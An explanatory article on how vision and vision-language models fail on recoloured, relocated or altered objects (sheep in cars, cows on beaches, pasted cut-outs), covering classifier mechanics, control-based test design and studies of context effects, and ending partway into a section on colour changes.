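# Unusual-input tests for vision models: recoloured, relocated and altered objects, and what the results show about concept understanding

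## How image models name objects, and what an unusual-input test changes

In an unusual-input test, the tester changes a familiar object's colour, surroundings, position or parts while keeping the correct answer known, then checks image-recognition software's answer against it. Typical cases are an orange sheep, a goat in a tree, a chair on its side and a dog with five legs. Most people name such things easily. Vision models, the neural networks that turn a picture into a label or a sentence, failed on many of them in the 2010s, and later models still fail on some. Researchers disagree about why, and about what the failures imply for the claim that a model has a concept of a sheep.

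### Sheep in the wrong places

In early March 2018 Janelle Shane, a research scientist in optics, published a collection of such failures on her blog, AI Weirdness, and the magazine Nautilus reprinted it as *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018). She had given photographs of green hillsides to Microsoft Azure's computer-vision service, which returns a list of tags and a one-sentence caption for any picture. The service tagged every landscape of this type "sheep", but Shane zoomed all the way in and found no sheep.

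Shane then looked for the opposite case, real sheep away from grass. The photographs came from an appeal on Twitter, whose wording survives as the title of a forum discussion, Lexica's *Does anyone have a picture of sheep in a really unusual place?* (2018). Sheep indoors were identified as cats. Sheep on leashes were identified as dogs, as were sheep or goats in someone's arms. Sheep in cars were identified as dogs or cats, sheep in water sometimes as birds or polar bears, and sheep with orange paint on them as flowers. Goats in trees were identified as birds, or possibly giraffes. Shane's explanation was that the networks match patterns, so furlike texture plus a lot of green yields "sheep", and fur plus kitchen shapes yields "cat".

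The empty hillsides are the strongest evidence here, because a single picture tagged "sheep" with no sheep in it proves that the tag does not require a sheep. Shane later came close to a controlled test. In *The art of asking nicely* (AI Weirdness, 2021), she describes erasing the sheep from a picture that Azure had captioned "a herd of sheep grazing on a lush green hillside". Azure returned the same caption. This is only one picture, but it can be compared with the original, and she set out to remove only the sheep.

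The pictures of sheep in odd places are weaker evidence. A sheep in a car typically sits behind glass in poor light, shows only its head and shoulders, fills far more of the frame than a sheep on a distant hill, and has no flock around it. Any of these differences might lead the software to label it a "dog". Nobody tested the same animal in a field for comparison, and the post doesn't report how many pictures the software got right. People are also more likely to share a funny mistake than a correct caption.

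Such software also failed on ordinary pictures. *Rich Image Captioning in the Wild* (Tran, He and colleagues, 2016) describes a captioning system that Microsoft Research put online for public use. Human judges rated its captions excellent or good for 73.4% of a sample from COCO, the photograph collection that supplied much of its training data. For a sample of Instagram pictures, many of them filtered or abstract, the figure was 31.5%, rising to 47.9% when the system replaced its low-confidence captions with a cautious template. Azure may not have run this network in 2018, but if captioners of that generation went wrong on half or more of the pictures people post online, a wrong caption for a sheep in a car may have nothing to do with the car.

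Shane also used two programs. Most of the examples in her Twitter thread came from *NeuralTalk2*, an open-source captioner whose released version was trained on COCO captions, and this training may explain some of the errors. COCO is a set of 328,000 everyday photographs that Lin, Maire and colleagues presented in *Microsoft COCO* (2014). They considered "goat" as one of 272 candidate categories, but it is not among the ten animals that *Highlighting What Matters* (2025), a paper on image search, lists for the finished set: giraffe, zebra, bear, elephant, cow, sheep, horse, dog, cat and bird. Apart from the flowers, every wrong name that Shane's post reports for a sheep or a goat is on that list or is a kind of bear. COCO's captions are free text, so the word "goat" could still occur in them. Even so, the errors of a program trained on few goats and thousands of giraffes are poor evidence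 of how trees affect the recognition of goats.

The results also date from 2018. Microsoft now recommends version 4.0 of the service, which has better models, so the errors don't describe what Azure returns today.

### From a picture to a word

An image classifier is a model that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Its builders start with pictures that people have labelled. For COCO, eight paid workers looked at each photograph, and a category counted as present if any of the eight marked it. The network takes in the pixels and computes one score for each label on its list. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

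p(label i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the score for label i and the sum runs over every label. During training, an algorithm compares the probability of the correct label with 1, adjusts the network's internal weights slightly so as to raise that probability, and repeats this over many thousands or millions of pictures. The label belongs to the whole picture. Nothing in the procedure marks which pixels are the sheep, so if grass helps to predict "sheep", the weights that respond to grass grow along with those that respond to wool. A rule that works only while such a correlation holds is a shortcut.

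Softmax makes a classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so when the score for one label falls and the others stay the same, the other labels gain the lost probability in proportion to what they already had. This matters for reading Shane's examples. Suppose a classifier with three labels gives a photograph of a sheep in a field the scores sheep 4, dog 2 and cat 1 (invented numbers). The probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. If the same sheep appears in a kitchen and only the sheep score changes, falling to 1, "dog" becomes the top label with 58%, even though the picture is no more doglike. A classifier with no "goat" label can only give a goat one of its other labels.

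Taggers such as Azure's return a list of tags rather than one label. Tran and colleagues used a sigmoid output, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which scores each tag separately, so "sheep" and "grass" do not compete. The sample response in Microsoft's *Image tagging* has 23 tags for a picture of a house, from "grass" at 0.996 down to "landscaping" at 0.854. A wrong "sheep" tag in such a list is a milder error than a classifier's single wrong answer, and whether it appears depends on the cut-off the user sets.

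Captioning systems add a model of language. In *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*, Fang, Deng and colleagues (2014) laid the groundwork for Microsoft's system. They trained detectors for individual words from whole-image captions, which can indicate that a picture contains a sheep but not where it is. A separate language model, fitted to more than 400,000 descriptions, assembled the detected words into candidate sentences, and another model ranked these by how well they matched the image. NeuralTalk2 and Google's *Show and Tell* (2016) instead use one network to process the image and a second to write the caption word by word. Training maximises the probability of the human caption given the picture, which is the product of the probabilities of each word given the picture and the words before it. Expectations can therefore affect the caption through both the image and the preceding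 words. A green slope can raise the score for "sheep", and so can the words "a herd of". One reader in Lexica's thread gave Azure a painting of Jesus holding a lamb and got "a man talking on a cell phone", with a confidence of 0.47. Many photographs show a man holding something near his head, but the object is rarely a lamb.

Image models began to move away from the fixed list in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers (a vector) of the same length. For each batch of N image-text pairs, the training algorithm computes the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, for all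 N × N combinations of image and text. It then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. The team used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared more than a billion combinations.

To name an object with CLIP, the tester writes the candidate answers as text ("a photo of a sheep", "a photo of a goat"). A softmax converts each text's similarity to the image into a probability, and the most probable text is the answer. Adding a candidate takes one more line of text and no new training. The answer must be one of the candidates, and their similarities can be close. CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned factor of up to 100 before the softmax. When the factor is 100, a difference of 0.01 in cosine similarity makes one answer 2.7 times as probable as the other.

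A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. An image encoder, often trained the way CLIP was, converts the image into a series of vectors. A large language model takes these vectors along with the words of the question and generates a reply one piece of text at a time, without needing a list of candidate answers. It also draws on what it learned from text before it was given any images, and *CounterCount* (2026), a study of counting errors, traces many of these models' biases to that earlier learning. If someone asks how many legs the dog in a photograph has, the answer depends both on the picture and on the large amount of text in which dogs have four legs.

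### The parts of a sound test

A test needs an unchanged control image for every changed one. Otherwise, when a model fails on an orange sheep, nobody can tell whether the colour caused the failure or the model fails on that sheep in any colour. *Breaking Common Sense* (2023) introduced WHOOPS!, a set of deliberately strange synthetic pictures, and paired 100 of them with ordinary versions. For example, a picture of Einstein holding a smartphone is paired with one of him holding a notebook.

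The two pictures should differ in only one respect. Pairs of existing photographs rarely meet this condition, so experimenters edit pictures, cut objects out and paste them onto new backgrounds, or generate images from scratch. Each method leaves traces, such as a hard edge around the pasted sheep or a shadow that falls the wrong way. A careful tester therefore makes the control picture the same way, for example by cutting out the sheep and pasting it back into a field.

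People have to agree on the correct answer. This is easy for a goat in a tree and harder for a toy sheep or a sheep-shaped chair, and the tester should decide beforehand whether "lamb" or "animal" counts. Microsoft's *Characteristics and limitations for using Image Analysis* similarly advises customers to collect test data that human judges have tagged. A separate human baseline records how well a new group of people score on the same pictures under the same conditions. It also reveals bad images, because if an edit has turned a fifth leg into a smudge, people will miss it too.

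The simplest measure is the drop in accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on the control images minus the share on the changed images. Some tests use counterfactual images, which are edited so that a familiar object contradicts common knowledge. The canonical answer is the one that is right for the ordinary object, such as four legs for a dog. These tests can also measure the bias rate, which is the share of answers on counterfactual images that give the canonical answer instead of what the picture shows.

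Suppose a tester takes 100 photographs of dogs, edits a fifth leg into each, and asks a vision model how many legs each dog has. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Right on the 100 originals | Right on the 100 edited | Drop (points) | Answered "four" on the edited (bias rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 95 | 3 | 2% |
| Model A | 96 | 30 | 66 | 63% |
| Model B | 96 | 30 | 66 | 8% |

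The people's scores show that the fifth leg is visible. The two models' scores drop by the same amount, but their errors are very different. Model A mostly answers "four", as if the edit were not there. Model B's wrong answers are scattered over three, six and seven, which looks more like bad counting, or confusion caused by the editing, than an expectation that dogs have four legs.

The original pictures are also less informative than they seem. A program that ignores the picture and always prints "four" scores 100% on them, and only the edited pictures expose it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading vision-language models of the time averaged 17.05% accuracy when counting things like the stripes on an altered Adidas logo. That figure shows that the models failed, but identifying the kind of failure also requires the controls and the bias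 rate.

### Naming, reporting and noticing

Unusual-input tests often don't separate whether a model can name the object, whether it can report what is odd about the object, and whether it can detect that the scene is odd.

Shane's examples are evidence only about naming. A tagger can't remark that a sheep doesn't belong in a kitchen, so we can't conclude anything from its failure to do so. A model can also name an object correctly but misreport its details. The models that Vo and colleagues tested missed a fourth stripe added to the Adidas logo, which normally has three. Recognising the brand may well have caused the error by supplying the usual number, whereas someone who didn't know the brand would just count the stripes.

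A model can describe an unusual picture correctly without recognising that it is unusual. If it answers "five" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has, it has read the picture correctly, whether or not it represents the fact that dogs normally have four. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) uses this difference to distinguish its test from WHOOPS!. The paper's questions check whether a model reads a picture correctly when language suggests a different answer, while WHOOPS! requires a model to judge strangeness. That judgement can depend on outside knowledge. For example, a lit candle in a tightly sealed jar is odd only to someone who knows that flames need oxygen. *Through the Looking Glass* (2025) makes a related observation about the picture of Einstein with a smartphone, in which each part is normal and only the combination is strange.

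*CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest attempt to test these abilities separately. The researchers collected 361 real photographs and screenshots from four Reddit forums, of which 309 contain an anomaly and 52 are normal. They asked eight models to describe any anomalies and scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of reported anomalies that were real with the share of real anomalies that the model reported. With a plain prompt, the models averaged 37 out of 100, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reached 51.2. When the researchers told the models what the anomaly was and asked why it was anomalous, the average score was about 85.

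These models, which their makers have since replaced, could explain far more anomalies than they could find. The real gap may be smaller than the difference in scores, because the scores measure different things and a description of the anomaly gives away part of the explanation. A messy street photograph may also contain a second oddity that the annotators didn't mark, and a model that finds it loses points. But if a model gives the right reason once someone points out the anomaly, a lack of common sense can't be its main problem.

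Asking a model whether a picture is odd hints that it might be, and a model that always answered "strange" would score perfectly on a set of only strange pictures. The WEIRD task in *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025), which extends WHOOPS!, uses equal numbers of weird and normal images, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

A vision-language model's descriptions can also show that a picture is strange, even if the model never says so. *Through the Looking Glass* starts from the observation that these models may produce contradictory facts about pictures that defy common sense. Its method collects short factual statements from a model and trains a small, separate classifier on them to tell strange pictures from normal ones. On WHOOPS!, this method beat more elaborate ones.

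## Familiar objects in unexpected places

Images of a sheep in a car or a goat in a tree test the effect of context, which means everything in the image except the object to be named. A model relies on context to the extent that its answer changes when the surroundings change and the object stays the same. Some reliance is useful, because a pale blur on a hillside is more likely to be a sheep than a polar bear, and a model that ignored the hillside would make more mistakes on ordinary photographs. A test therefore has to measure how strongly the surroundings affect the answer and whether that effect is too strong given what the object itself looks like.

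### How much the surroundings should count

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a standard. For a choice between "sheep" and "dog" it is:

P(sheep | object, context) / P(dog | object, context) = [P(sheep | context) / P(dog | context)] × [P(object | sheep) / P(object | dog)]

Here "object" means how the animal looks in the picture. The first factor on the right is the odds from the context alone, or the number of sheep per dog in that kind of place. The second factor is the strength of the evidence from the animal's appearance, or how many times more likely a sheep is to look like this than a dog is.

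In an example with invented numbers, sheep outnumber dogs 4 to 1 in photographs of fields, and dogs outnumber sheep 200 to 1 in photographs of cars. A bit of fleece seen in poor light favours sheep over dog by 50 to 1, and a clear view of the animal favours sheep by 5,000 to 1.

| Photograph | Odds from the context | Evidence from the animal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleece in poor light, in a field | 4 to 1 for sheep | 50 to 1 for sheep | 200 to 1 for sheep |
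| Fleece in poor light, in a car | 200 to 1 for dog | 50 to 1 for sheep | 4 to 1 for dog |
| Clear view, in a car | 200 to 1 for dog | 5,000 to 1 for sheep | 25 to 1 for sheep |

In the second row, "dog" is the best guess even when the animal is a sheep, because four out of five such pictures would show a dog. Some of the pictures of sheep in cars that Azure tagged as dogs may have been of this kind. In the third row, "dog" is a mistake. A model could make it by extracting too little information from the clear view, so that the evidence for a sheep falls from 5,000 to 1 to less than 200 to 1. It could also start from odds that favour dogs too heavily. If dogs outnumbered sheep in cars by 100,000 to 1 in the training pictures, "dog" would still be ahead by 20 to 1 even with the clear view.

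The formula assumes that a sheep looks the same everywhere. Glass and poor light change how a real sheep in a car looks, so the location affects the visual evidence as well as the odds of finding one there. The standard also depends on which pictures the model will be given. Many experiments show every object on every kind of background equally often, so the background gives no information about the object. A model that weighs context perfectly for ordinary photographs will still lose some accuracy on these images. This loss shows that the model relies on context, but it shows over-reliance only if the objects are clearly visible.

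### Photographs from new and unlikely places

The best-known example after Shane's sheep is the cow on the beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran photographs of cows through Clarifai, a commercial tagging service. For cows on an alpine pasture, the first tag was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach photograph, the first five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another, the first five included "mammal", at 0.96, but not "cow". The three photographs were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happened. The figure also prints only five tags for each photograph, so "cow" may have ranked sixth or lower.

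Their main experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Nobody frames the picture, and the background at each site hardly changes. The team used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, showing 15 classes of animal, and trained a classifier on some of the images from ten of the sites. They tested it on images taken at those ten sites on other days and on images from nine new sites. It misnamed 19.06% of the animals at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones.

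When the team trained and tested on pictures cropped to a box around the animal, the error rate fell to 8.14% at the old sites and 19.56% at the new ones. Cropping removes most of the background, and it cut the difference between old and new sites from 22 percentage points to 11, so the scenery probably explains part of the difference. But the error rate still more than doubled at the new sites, which also differ in light, angle, distance and type of camera, since some cameras use infrared and some a white flash. A bobcat at a new site is also still somewhere bobcats normally live, so the experiment shows that unfamiliar surroundings cause errors, but not that unlikely ones do. *WildIng* (2026), a paper on recognising wildlife in new regions, still tests on these photographs, and lists motion blur, darkness and vegetation in front of the animal among their difficulties.

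For *FOCUS*, Kattakinda and Feizi (2022) looked for objects in unlikely places by typing queries such as "car in rain" into search engines. They kept around 21,000 photographs of ten kinds of object: trucks, cars, planes, ships, cats, dogs, horses, deer, frogs and birds. Paid workers labelled the time of day, weather and location. The researchers called a combination uncommon if it was rare in the collection, such as ships indoors, which appeared in only five photographs. They also counted planes on water as uncommon. Seaplanes are common enough, but ImageNet, the labelled photograph collection used to train most classifiers of the time, has only airliners and warplanes.

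They then compared the accuracy of eight models in common and uncommon settings. Accuracy fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in uncommon locations, 17 to 23 in uncommon weather, and 0 to 12 at night. CLIP, the model trained on internet pictures and their text, lost the least in uncommon locations and at night, and tied for the smallest loss in uncommon weather.

The figure for weather is hard to interpret as an effect of context, because fog and falling snow also hide the object. The figure for location is easier to interpret, though photographers rarely shoot a ship on grass from the angle they use for a ship at sea. The scoring also affects the results, because the ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000 labels and any label outside the ten kinds of object counts as wrong. One of the printed errors, "seashore" for a picture with a lot of water in it, may describe the scene rather than the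 object. A classifier called ResNet-50 labelled a wet tabby cat in water "brown bear", which looks more like a real confusion and resembles Azure's tagging of sheep in water as polar bears.

Kattakinda and Feizi also retrained the last layer of seven of the models on 70% of their photographs. On the remaining photographs, accuracy in uncommon settings rose for every model. ViT-B/16 gained the most, with increases of 40% on pictures with one uncommon attribute and 56% on pictures with two. Some of this improvement may come only from learning which ten answers the test accepts. But the earlier layers did not change, so their output must already have contained enough information to name many of the objects that the original model got wrong.

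### Cut-out objects on borrowed backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They sorted the pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. In one set, each object got a background from another picture of its own class. In a second set, the background came from a class chosen at random. Both sets involve the same cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

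Without the control, the team would have greatly overstated the effect of a mismatched background. The ImageNet-trained model with the smallest difference between the two kinds of composite was right on 96.2% of the untouched photographs, 82.3% of the composites with a same-class background and 76.3% of those with a random one. Its accuracy fell by 20 points from the original photographs to the random backgrounds, but only 6 of those points come from the mismatch. About 14 come from the pasting, or from losing the particular scene in which the object was photographed. Across the models trained on ImageNet, the difference due to mismatch ranged from 6 to 14 points. It ranged from 13 to 22 points for models that the team trained on the nine classes alone, and they couldn't explain why it was larger.

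Backgrounds were also informative on their own. When Xiao and colleagues trained models on pictures with the object removed, the models identified the missing object's class 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The team estimated that for about 35% of the test pictures, ordinary models needed the background to classify the object correctly.

The paper's most quoted number is 87.5%, the share of objects for which the team could find at least one background that made a model answer with the background's class. This is the worst case after a search through many backgrounds, and a typical background has a much weaker effect. Even the most misleading insect background made the model answer "insect" for only about half of the non-insect objects.

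Training on randomly mixed backgrounds made a model much less dependent on them. It scored 17.3 points higher on random backgrounds than a model trained on ordinary pictures, but lower on ordinary pictures. The Bayesian example would lead one to expect this, because the training removed a usually reliable source of information. More encouragingly, more accurate models tended to benefit more from the background but lose less accuracy when it was misleading.

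A pasted object can also disturb the recognition of things around it. In 2018, researchers tested object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object they find, by pasting an object from one photograph, such as an elephant, into another, such as a picture of a living room. The detectors sometimes missed the elephant altogether. Moving it slightly could change its label, change the labels of other objects in the room, or make the detector miss those objects. An object and its context therefore can't be treated as separate inputs to such a network, because the elephant is part of the context for every other object in the room. However, the examples are selected failures, so they give little indication of how often detectors fail this way. Traces of the pasting may also cause some of the errors.

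### How accuracy falls with distance

These experiments classify backgrounds as either matching or mismatching the object. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) built a test, ImageNet-OOC1k, in which the degree of mismatch varies. They erased the main object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, used software to fill the gap and checked each result by eye. They also assembled a library of 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet classes.

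To measure the distance between an object and a background, they used the last layer of trained classifiers. This layer holds one vector for each label. The score for a label depends on how well its vector lines up with the vector that the network has computed for the image. Labels that the network treats as similar tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. For labels i and j with vectors uᵢ and uⱼ, the distance is 1 minus their cosine similarity:

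Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The team computed it for every pair of labels in ten classifiers, put the ten sets of distances on a common scale, averaged them and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. The distance between an object and a background is the distance between that object's label and the label of the object they had erased. If they had erased a hen, the nearest labels are other birds.

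The paper's "semantic distance" is unusual because it doesn't depend on whether two things are found together. A saddle belongs in a stable, but it may count as distant because it looks nothing like the horse erased from the picture.

For the main experiment, the team pasted objects from all 918 classes onto 260 of the backgrounds, which gave 953,862 composite images, and tested 35 models on them. Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35. It was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the 25 most distant classes than for the 25 nearest, with an average drop of 14.5 points. The models included convolutional networks (which build up an image from small overlapping regions), vision transformers (a newer design) and one version of CLIP, but no vision-language models.

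In composite images, things other than the background can also vary. The team chose the size and position of objects without regard to distance, and both were nearly the same at all distances. They then adjusted statistically for size, position, and differences in difficulty between backgrounds and between cut-outs, which reduced the average fall from 14.5 to 9.9 points. Roughly a third of the raw effect may therefore come from which cut-outs were at which distance. In a separate sample, adjusting for visible edges around the pasted objects changed almost nothing.

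Models scored 12 to 16 points lower on objects against plain black, white or noisy backgrounds than on objects in their original photographs, so the surroundings normally help. When the object was erased and only the background remained, six representative models still gave the object's label 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 labels. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, compared with about 3% by chance.

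These facts should produce a steady decline if the network's vector for a composite image is roughly the sum of a part due to the object and a part due to the background. The measurements on backgrounds alone indicate that the background's part leans towards the vector of the erased object. It therefore adds most to the scores of labels whose vectors are close to that one, and progressively less to those of labels further away. If a hen is erased from a farmyard, the background adds something to the score for an owl pasted in its place, but little or nothing to the score for a teapot.

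The decline depends on using a distance taken from classifiers, as this explanation predicts. When the team derived distances from three other networks by training a new classifying layer on each, accuracy again fell. But when they measured distance by how similar the pictures of two classes look in one of those networks, accuracy fell and then rose, ending about 2 points above where it began. Accuracy also fell and then rose with distances based on the words for the classes or on the classes' positions in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning. The paper's main claim, that recognition "declines monotonically with semantic distance", therefore holds for a distance that classifiers learn in order to tell classes apart, but not for the WordNet distance, which comes closest to a dictionary's idea of meaning. Nobody has checked any of these distances against people's judgements of what is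 out of place.

The decline is also an average over 260 backgrounds, and on 76 of them accuracy tended to rise with distance. The backgrounds with the clearest decline were mostly nature scenes, while weak or reversed trends were more common in places such as houses and streets. Bersch and colleagues speculate that a seascape creates stronger expectations than a living room, which may hold almost anything. This would fit the Bayesian account, in which a context that allows for many objects changes the odds very little.

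### Objects found and then lost

A network may give a wrong answer on a composite because it extracted too little information from the object, or because it extracted enough but weighed it badly against the background. Accuracy figures can't distinguish these causes, so Bersch and colleagues looked inside a vision transformer, the same ViT-B/16 that gained most from retraining in the earlier study of uncommon settings.

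ViT-B/16 divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid of square patches and computes a vector for each. A series of processing steps, called blocks, then mixes information between the patches. An additional vector, the class token, collects information from all the patches, and the last layer computes the final answer from that vector alone. The researchers also applied the last layer to each patch's vector, a technique known as the logit lens. This gives the label that the layer would assign based on that patch's vector alone.

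An error on the 75,000 composites counted as "found-but-lost" if at least 20 patches had received the correct label, and as "no detection" if fewer had. The model named 57.2% of the objects correctly. Another 14.1% were found but lost, which leaves about 29% with no detection. Found-but-lost cases therefore made up roughly a third of the errors.

In 98.7% of the found-but-lost cases, the correct label was among the model's five most probable answers, typically in second place. In the no-detection cases, it was in the top five 37% of the time and typically ranked ninth. The patches and the class token moved together until the last block, where the patches continued to shift towards the object but the class token shifted back.

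The team then tested a correction rule, which replaced the model's first answer with its second when the two scores were close, the patches supporting the second answer formed a tighter cluster, and the two labels were not near neighbours. The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost cases and 428 other errors but made 456 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 5.7 percentage points. The team had chosen the thresholds on the same 75,000 images, so this figure is an upper-end estimate of what the rule can do. The same rule, applied unchanged to four other transformers, produced gains of 0.9 to 1.9 points. In the smallest of these, the correct answers it made wrong outnumbered the found-but-lost cases it corrected, and the net gain came only from other errors it happened to fix.

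The name "found-but-lost" also implies more than the method can establish. A cut-out covers about a tenth of the picture on average, or some 20 patches, but in found-but-lost cases about 54 patches had the object's label, so many of them must lie outside the object. By the late blocks every patch has received information from the others, so a patch's label doesn't depend only on what is in that square. The analysis doesn't show what causes the class token to turn back, and the team didn't run it on convolutional networks.

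Accuracy fell as objects got further from their backgrounds, mostly because of additional no-detection errors, where few patches ever indicated the object. The number of found-but-lost errors changed only modestly. In the terms of the Bayesian example, an unsuitable background seems to go along mainly with weaker evidence from the object inside the network, and less often with strong evidence that the final step fails to use.

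### Asking a vision-language model what is there

Vision-language models can answer questions about particular objects, so researchers can test the effect of context without editing the picture. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) started with 50 yes-or-no questions from POPE, an existing test of whether models can tell if an object is present in a photograph. They kept each photograph and correct answer but changed the object to one whose presence or absence was less expected. For a photograph of a baseball field, they asked about a vehicle instead of a baseball bat, and both were present. For one of a cow in the countryside, they asked about a sheep instead of a truck, and neither was present.

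Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and about 58 to 61 on the new ones. The score is F1, averaged over the questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no". On a balanced set like this one, random answers would score about 50.

Low-level visual difficulty could still explain the drop. Li and colleagues rule it out because the images are identical, but the object being asked about is different, and a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be smaller or more hidden than a bat in the batter's hands. With 50 hand-picked questions, a few such cases could make a large difference.

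Their full benchmark, ORIC-Bench, has 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO photographs. To find objects that are present but unexpected, the researchers gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a photograph, but not the photograph itself, and asked whether one of the smaller objects would be there too. They kept the smaller objects for which GPT-5 answered "no". To find objects that are absent but expected, they took the missing objects that CLIP matched most closely to a similar photograph.

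The drop on this larger set was much smaller. GPT-5 scored 78.6, down from 88.6 on POPE, and Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of the 18 models, scored 79.6, down from 88.0. GPT-5 missed 29% of the objects that were present and reported 11% of those that were absent. In the paper's examples, it missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none, both of which are errors the context would suggest.

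ORIC-Bench contains more small objects than POPE, 45% against 28%, which accounts for part of the difference. But GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, also did worse on ORIC-Bench within each size class, finding 84% of large objects against 94% in POPE. When objects were chosen at random under the same procedure, GPT-5 found 82% of those present, against 72% when the researchers selected unexpected ones. This is a better comparison than the one with POPE, and it suggests an effect of around 10 percentage points, though the selection also favours smaller objects. The design is somewhat unfair to GPT-5, because the model was used to help select questions that would contradict its own predictions.

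A little training can reduce the fault. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions of the same type, rewarding correct answers, and its score rose from 79.6 to 82.8. The gain came mostly from fewer reports of objects that weren't there. The share of present objects it found rose by only slightly more than one point.

### People out of context

People also do worse when an object is out of place. In 1975, the psychologist Stephen Palmer showed people a drawing of a scene and then flashed a drawing of a single object. After seeing a kitchen, they identified a loaf of bread more reliably than a mailbox. Irving Biederman and colleagues reported in 1982 that people were slower and less accurate at detecting objects that floated in the air or didn't belong in the scene. Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter (2004) flashed colour photographs for 80 milliseconds and found that people named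 an object more accurately when its background suited it.

These experiments deliberately used very short glimpses, because with unlimited time almost everyone can name a mailbox in a kitchen. A short glimpse, like the poor light in the Bayesian example, weakens the evidence from the object, so context should count for more. The results therefore show that people use context, but not that they over-use it. A model has the whole photograph available throughout its computation, so a similar drop in its accuracy on clear pictures is harder to explain as a reasonable use of context.

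Kattakinda and Feizi describe the difference similarly. They say people depend on context when an object is partly hidden but not when it is recognisable by itself, whereas models use context indiscriminately. The claim is plausible, but their study didn't test people. Neither did the experiment with 953,862 composites, so nobody knows how many of those pasted objects people would name. *When Pigs Fly* (2021), by Philipp Bomatter and colleagues, tested people and models on the same computer-rendered household scenes. The scenes varied in whether objects obeyed gravity, had a normal size and belonged in the room. People, too, were less accurate when objects were out of context.

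In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025), Klara Janouskova and colleagues argue against removing context, because it can be useful. They propose locating the object first, recognising it both on its own and with its surroundings, and then combining the results. In effect, this keeps the two factors of Bayes' rule separate until the end. Xiao and colleagues' results support the argument, since training on random backgrounds made their model robust but less accurate on ordinary pictures. The approach depends on locating the object, so it can't help when the system fails to find an object in an unlikely place.

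### The goat in the tree

None of these experiments fully covers the goat in a tree, because more than its location is unusual. A goat on a branch stands with its feet close together and its body at a slant. The photographer is usually below, so the picture shows the goat's belly and a dark outline against the sky, partly hidden by leaves. The location or any of these other differences could have led Azure to tag such goats as birds.

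They can also combine. Suppose an eye-level view of the animal favours goat over bird by 5,000 to 1, and a dark outline from below by only 20 to 1. Suppose also that goats and birds are equally common in pictures of pastures, but birds outnumber goats 1,000 to 1 in pictures of trees. These numbers are again invented.

| | Eye-level view | Outline from below |
|---|---|---|
| In a pasture | 5,000 to 1 for goat | 20 to 1 for goat |
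| In a tree | 5 to 1 for goat | 50 to 1 for bird |

In this example, the model recognises the goat when either the place or the viewpoint changes, but not when both do. A tester who changed only one at a time would find no errors and might conclude that neither matters. Testing only with real photographs of goats in trees would produce many errors, and the tester might attribute them all to the tree.

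To separate the effects of place, pose and viewpoint, a tester needs pictures of every combination. Two options for each make eight kinds of picture, including a goat in a climbing pose, seen from below, against a pasture. Computer rendering is the easiest way to make them, because a flat cut-out can't be turned to show its underside. The composites in ImageNet-OOC1k include backgrounds with trees, but the software rotated the cut-outs by at most 10 degrees and placed them at random, so an animal may hover beside a branch instead of standing on it. Other tests, such as ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed at odd angles, focus on pose and viewpoint.

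## Objects in the wrong colour

A diagnostic colour is one that helps to identify a kind of object. Yellow is diagnostic for bananas, but no colour is diagnostic for cars, which come in many colours. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) looked for objects with a strong typical colour, using an older survey in which people listed the common features of everyday things. They found 190 objects for which at least 30% of respondents gave the same colour.

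Repainting a car changes little of the evidence about what it is, but repainting a banana removes a useful clue and may add a misleading one. Sheep fall between the two, because white, brown and black fleeces are normal but orange ones aren't. That may be why the software in Shane's collection tagged orange-painted sheep as flowers.

### Four ways to change a colour

A digital picture usually stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, one for each colour channel (red, green and blue). A typical orange pixel is (255, 165, 0), and testers can change it in four ways.

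| Method | The orange pixel becomes | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | (171, 171, 171) | Removes all hues and keeps the brightness |
| Swapped channels | (165, 0, 255), a violet | Gives wrong hues to the object and the background |
| Rotated hue | Any hue the tester picks | Does the same, by an amount the tester controls |
| Recolouring the object alone | Any hue the tester picks | Gives the object a wrong hue and leaves the background as it was |

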